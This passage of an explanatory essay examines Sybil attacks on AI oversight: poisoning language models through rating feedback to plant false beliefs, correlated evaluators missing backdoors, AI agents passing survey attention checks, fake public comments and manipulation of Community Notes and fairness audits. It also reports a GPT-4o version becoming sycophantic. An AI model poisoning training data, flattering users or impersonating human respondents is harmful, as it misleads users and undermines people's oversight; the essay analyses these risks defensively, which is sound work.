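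The training method also mattered. With another common method, the model chose the false claim about the animal in only about 11% of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is much lower than 65%.

As with poisoned documents, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the poisoned ratings still led the model to choose the false financial news 73% of the time. So honest users may not be able to protect a model just by outnumbering an attacker.

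A limit on ratings per account would force the attacker to open more accounts, just as it would for documents. Training on a random sample of ratings would force them to open even more. If the developer used only 1% of ratings, the attacker would have to submit about 20,000 to get 200 into the training data.

Companies disclose little about how they filter ratings. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about the problem but couldn't test the providers' private safeguards. They showed that when GPT-5 was prompted to choose between the attacker's answer and a correct one, it gave the attacker's answer about 43% of the time. This confirms only the first step of the attack, because they couldn't train GPT-5 on their ratings.

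Feedback can also cause problems without an attacker. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account of how a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree with users). Limiting each person to one account wouldn't prevent this, because many real people may reward flattery.

Hillel and colleagues report no case of anyone planting a false belief in a commercial model through ratings. Such an attack could be hard to notice, because the company would see only a few hundred ordinary-looking ratings and a model that still did well on its tests.

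## Public input and independent oversight of AI

Leaderboard votes and thumbs-up ratings record people's reactions to particular answers. Some developers and governments also ask the public what rules an AI system should follow, or rely on outside groups to check how it behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't decide these matters alone, partly because the people a system harms are well placed to recognise the harm. Outsiders may also find problems that a developer overlooked or would prefer not to report.

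The value of having several overseers depends on their independence. Suppose an evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a backdoor in a model. If five evaluators work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If one company secretly runs all five and uses the same tests each time, the chance is still 30%, and the public would then see five seemingly independent reports that found no backdoor.

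Evaluators with different owners can also make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same benchmark. If the errors of n evaluators have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With ρ = 0.5, ten evaluators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

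### How public exercises choose participants

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. A survey company recruited participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, and the organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

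Participants voted on one another's statements about how the AI should behave. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A model trained on the result showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and maths tests.

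In this process, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72% of both groups, so a minority large enough to form its own group could block a statement, but a smaller one could not. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring was stricter than that.

Scoring by groups would make an open version of the exercise easy to obstruct. Suppose group A has 700 members, group B has 300, and 90% of each agree with a statement, which gives it a score of 0.81. An attacker then adds 40 Sybil identities that reject this statement but otherwise vote like group B. Agreement in group B falls to 79% and the score to about 0.715, so the statement misses the cutoff even though 87% of all accounts support it. Getting an unpopular statement accepted is much harder. If only 40% of group B agreed, the attacker would need more than 600 Sybils in that group.

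In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decisions about AI. Anyone could apply, but the winning teams chose who took part in their experiments. One of them, the Meaning Alignment Institute, questioned a representative sample of 500 Americans. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about the rules it sets for its models. The Collective Intelligence Project also recruits participants for its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI.

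Taiwan's digital ministry organised an online assembly in March 2024 on using AI to protect the integrity of information. It texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, then selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population.

### Drawing names at random

Random selection makes a Sybil attack less useful if most of the names on the register are real. When organisers draw 100 names from a register of 10,000 real people and 100 fake ones, about one of the names drawn will be fake on average. The attacker can't choose which identities get in. The organisers also have only 100 people to check, so they can meet each of them.

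A randomly drawn panel will contain about the same share of fakes as the register it is drawn from. With 10,000 real names and 10,000 fake ones, half the panel is fake on average, and fakes hold a majority of seats in about 46% of draws. A larger panel doesn't help, since it would also be about half fake. The organisers need a register without fakes, so they still have to establish that each name belongs to a different person.

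Even a register with few fake names can produce a bad panel, because most real people decline such invitations, while an attacker can accept for every Sybil. Suppose a register has 10,000 real people and 500 fakes, so fewer than 5% of the names are fake. If 5% of the real people accept and the attacker accepts for all the fakes, the organisers have 500 real volunteers and 500 fake ones. Quotas can make this worse. If few young men from rural areas volunteer, an attacker can describe its Sybils as young rural men and fill most of the seats reserved for that group.

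Organisers can reduce the risk of a Sybil attack by checking volunteers before the final draw and holding the assembly in person. An attacker would then have to send a different person for every seat, which would require collusion and be harder to carry out.

### AI systems that answer surveys

Public input exercises that use recruited panels depend on survey companies to keep out fake participants. Researchers have traditionally caught careless or automated answers with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person.

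Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) accepts that such agents are almost impossible to detect, but argues the problem can be solved. Verasight sells survey panels, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse several different risks. One of them works for Prolific, another panel provider, and a second used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

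Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of AI in survey data so far. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, though an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous. The study measured how often agents answer surveys, so its findings are compatible with Westwood's demonstration of what an agent can do. Ordinary surveys offer an attacker little beyond a small payment, so a survey that determines how a widely used model behaves would be a more attractive target.

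People can run many survey accounts without AI. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researcher Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries answering for money. Litman also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook for MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Someone who buys 20 accounts can enter a survey 20 times, and each account may have a convincing history.

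### Fake comments in public consultations

Government consultations are usually open to anyone, and the best-documented case of mass fake participation occurred in one. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

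Both sides of the debate benefited from fake comments. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators couldn't identify the source of another 1.6 million opposing repeal.

The industry campaign hired marketing companies to sign people up. The companies copied names and addresses they already had without asking the people, and one used details stolen in a data breach. Because the names belonged to real people, checking them against a list of residents would not have exposed these comments. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

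US law limits what a mass-comment campaign can achieve. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) explain that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both handled public comments as federal officials, and they add that few comments in very large consultations contain information that could improve a rule. If an agency considers only the arguments, as Wikipedia editors are meant to, extra copies of a comment add nothing.

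The number of comments can still matter politically. According to internal documents that the attorney general obtained, the broadband campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Language models also weaken the protection by making it easy to write thousands of comments that all differ, so officials have to read them to find the few real contributions. Fake commenters can also invent evidence. If 50 fake nurses report that an AI system misdiagnosed their patients, an agency may give their accounts weight because of who they claim to be.

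It can be hard to establish what happened in a public consultation. Britain held one on smoking and vaping in October 2023. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the health department attributed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to bots. Nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and the department excluded them. Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions, according to a newspaper report quoted in Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026). If the department had counted every response, support would have appeared to be about 19%, assuming that all the genuine respondents answered the question.

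The flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, which a simple program could have produced, although news reports attributed them to AI bots. All but two contained answers to just three questions, which made them easy to spot. A language model could have filled in the rest of the form. The researchers who studied the case couldn't verify the department's method or find out who was responsible.

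In the second case, an air quality agency in Southern California considered charging fees on new gas heaters in 2025. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that opponents sent more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for such campaigns. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comment sent in their name.

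That result is worrying, but five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The comments may not have decided the outcome, because a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action and many residents had objected in person before the board rejected the fees by 7 votes to 5. In March 2026, state and local politicians asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

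Consultations on AI policy are exposed to the same tactics. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined comments urging it to withdraw the proposal (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). No case of mass fake comments in AI rule-making seems to have been documented so far, but that may only be because nobody has looked closely. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give every federal agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments.

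### Agreement between opposing sides

The best-known bridging method is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It originally published notes that a majority of raters found helpful. In March 2022 it began requiring support from raters with different points of view, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*.

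Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the core of the method. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating and iᵤ is the user's tendency to be generous or harsh. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ, measured on a single scale that usually corresponds to left and right in politics, and fₙ is the note's slant on the same scale. What remains, iₙ, is the note's quality. The software fits these values to all the ratings, with a penalty for extreme values, and a note normally needs a quality score above 0.40 to appear publicly.

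The effect is easiest to see if all raters have a viewpoint of either −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right). Leaving out μ, the users' tendencies and the penalty, a note's quality is then the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings:

| Ratings | Helpful ratings overall | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 90 on the left say helpful, 10 on the right say not | 90% | 0.50 |
| The same, plus 900 more on the left who say helpful | 99% | 0.50 |
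| The first case, plus 10 fake accounts on the right that say helpful | 91% | 0.75 |
| 80% of each side say helpful | 80% | 0.80 |

Because of the parts left out, these scores are higher than X's would be and can't be compared with the 0.40 threshold. Adding 900 supporters from one side does not raise the score, which protects the system against simple Sybil attacks. But adding ten accounts that appear to belong to the other side raises it by half.

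X's method infers an account's viewpoint only from how it has rated other notes. An attacker can therefore have some accounts vote like the left and others like the right for a while, then have all of them support the same note. In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues using X's public data, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median quality scores over the threshold. That figure assumes that the attacker's accounts can take up any viewpoint on the scale. It fell to 7.0% with the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. None of the notes that X's method rates as clearly unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

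They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. For example, if everyone who likes a note is moderately left-wing and someone further left rejects it, the software may calculate that the note becomes more popular toward the right. It may then raise its estimate of how helpful people in the middle would find the note.

To rate Community Notes on X, an account needs a phone number from a trusted carrier, which Selvam and colleagues price at about $3 a month. Ten accounts would cost about $30 a month. If only a random 1% of users could rate each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. X has adopted a milder version of this defence. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also calculates a separate score using only ratings it requested. If that score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note doesn't appear.

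The simulation left out X's other safeguards, such as searches for accounts that often rate the same notes, so it probably understates how hard a real attack would be, especially a repeated one. Most of the researchers who ran it work or have worked on Community Notes at X's sister company xAI, but the data and code are public, so others can check the results.

An attacker can also try to keep notes from appearing. In a simulation for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group suppressed every helpful note with a particular slant once it made up about 20% of raters. Other notes were unaffected. An outside observer could notice that notes with that slant had become rare, but would have to work out whether raters had coordinated or simply disliked them.

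Another difficulty with using this method to set rules for AI is that a single scale captures only the main division among raters, which on X is usually political. People who agree about politics may disagree about AI for other reasons, such as whether they are artists whose work developers use for training. A rule could have support from left and right while nearly every artist opposed it. Adding more scales might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the software could then treat differences in humour or writing style as differences of opinion.

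In 2025 X began letting AI programs write Community Notes but left the ratings to people. This makes it less important to know how many writers are real, since a note still needs support from raters on both sides. But AI writers can produce far more notes than people can rate carefully, and an attacker can keep submitting new versions of a misleading one. If each version had an independent 1% chance of being approved, the chance of at least one approval in 100 versions would be about 63%.

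### Who checks that auditors are independent

The Sybil problem also applies to auditors. A developer whose model has passed five outside audits appears more trustworthy than a developer whose model has passed only one, even if the same people conducted all five under different names.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when some auditors are dishonest. In the design, organisations such as hospitals and employers test a model together without showing one another their private data. Each asks the model its own questions and reports only how many concerned each of two groups of people and how many of those the model answered positively. The combined counts give the gap between the two groups' rates of positive answers, and the model passes if that gap is at most five percentage points.

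One tested model labelled 43.6% of comments mentioning Muslims as toxic, compared with 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians. If there were no defence, one dishonest auditor working alongside 20 honest ones could invent counts and gradually bring the apparent gap between these rates within the limit. Three dishonest auditors could do this after about a tenth of the audit.

A median works poorly here, as it can with training updates, because honest auditors have very different data. Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor's new report with that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor draws its questions from the same collection each time, so its results should stay fairly stable, whereas the attacker they modelled keeps changing its numbers to cancel out everyone else's. A report that differs from the auditor's past results by S standard deviations gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)²,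 so a report three standard deviations away gets a weight of one sixteenth.

In tests on a dataset of short biographies, 20 honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 dishonest ones. Unfair models passed 97% of audits with no defence, 24% with the median, and 3% with the defence. The defence was weakest against models that were only slightly too unfair to pass, which still got through 9% of audits.

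These results depend on two assumptions that are important for Sybil resistance. Somebody approves every auditor in advance, so nobody can join under several names, and dishonest auditors don't coordinate. An entity that controlled several auditors could easily coordinate them. An auditor's first report also always receives full weight, because there is nothing to compare it with, so if joining were free, an attacker could use each identity for one false report and then replace it.

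The paper doesn't explain how to decide which auditors to approve. Existing rules mostly concern an auditor's relationship with the company it audits. New York City, for example, requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules disqualify auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company that makes or uses it. The rules don't cover whether two auditors have the same owner, and the employer can choose which auditor to hire.

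Personhood credentials can't show that audit firms are independent of one another, because one owner can set up several firms with different staff. A regulator would need to know who owns and funds each auditor, and which tests and data it uses. The regulator could then assign auditors at random from an approved list, so that developers couldn't pick a friendly one. As with a citizens' panel, the result would be limited by the quality of the list.

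### Anonymous critics

Checking who funds an overseer conflicts with protecting people who criticise powerful organisations. An employee who reveals that a developer hid a failed safety test may lose their job. A personhood credential can hide a critic's name, but it doesn't show who is paying them. If the critic must prove they belong to a safety team of 12, the developer can narrow its search to those 12 people.

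How much an overseer needs to know about a contributor depends on how it will use the contribution. If a critic describes a prompt that makes a model reveal dangerous information, anyone with access to the model can try it, so the critic's identity hardly matters. A vote has no content to check, so the organiser has to know that each voter is a different person, though not who they are. Auditors who ask others to trust results that nobody can repeat should disclose their names and funding.

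A whistleblower's account of a private meeting is harder to deal with because others can't repeat the observation, and naming the whistleblower may end their career. A regulator or journalist can verify the person's identity and job, then keep both confidential. This protects the whistleblower and prevents one person from posing as several witnesses, but both sides have to trust the regulator or journalist.
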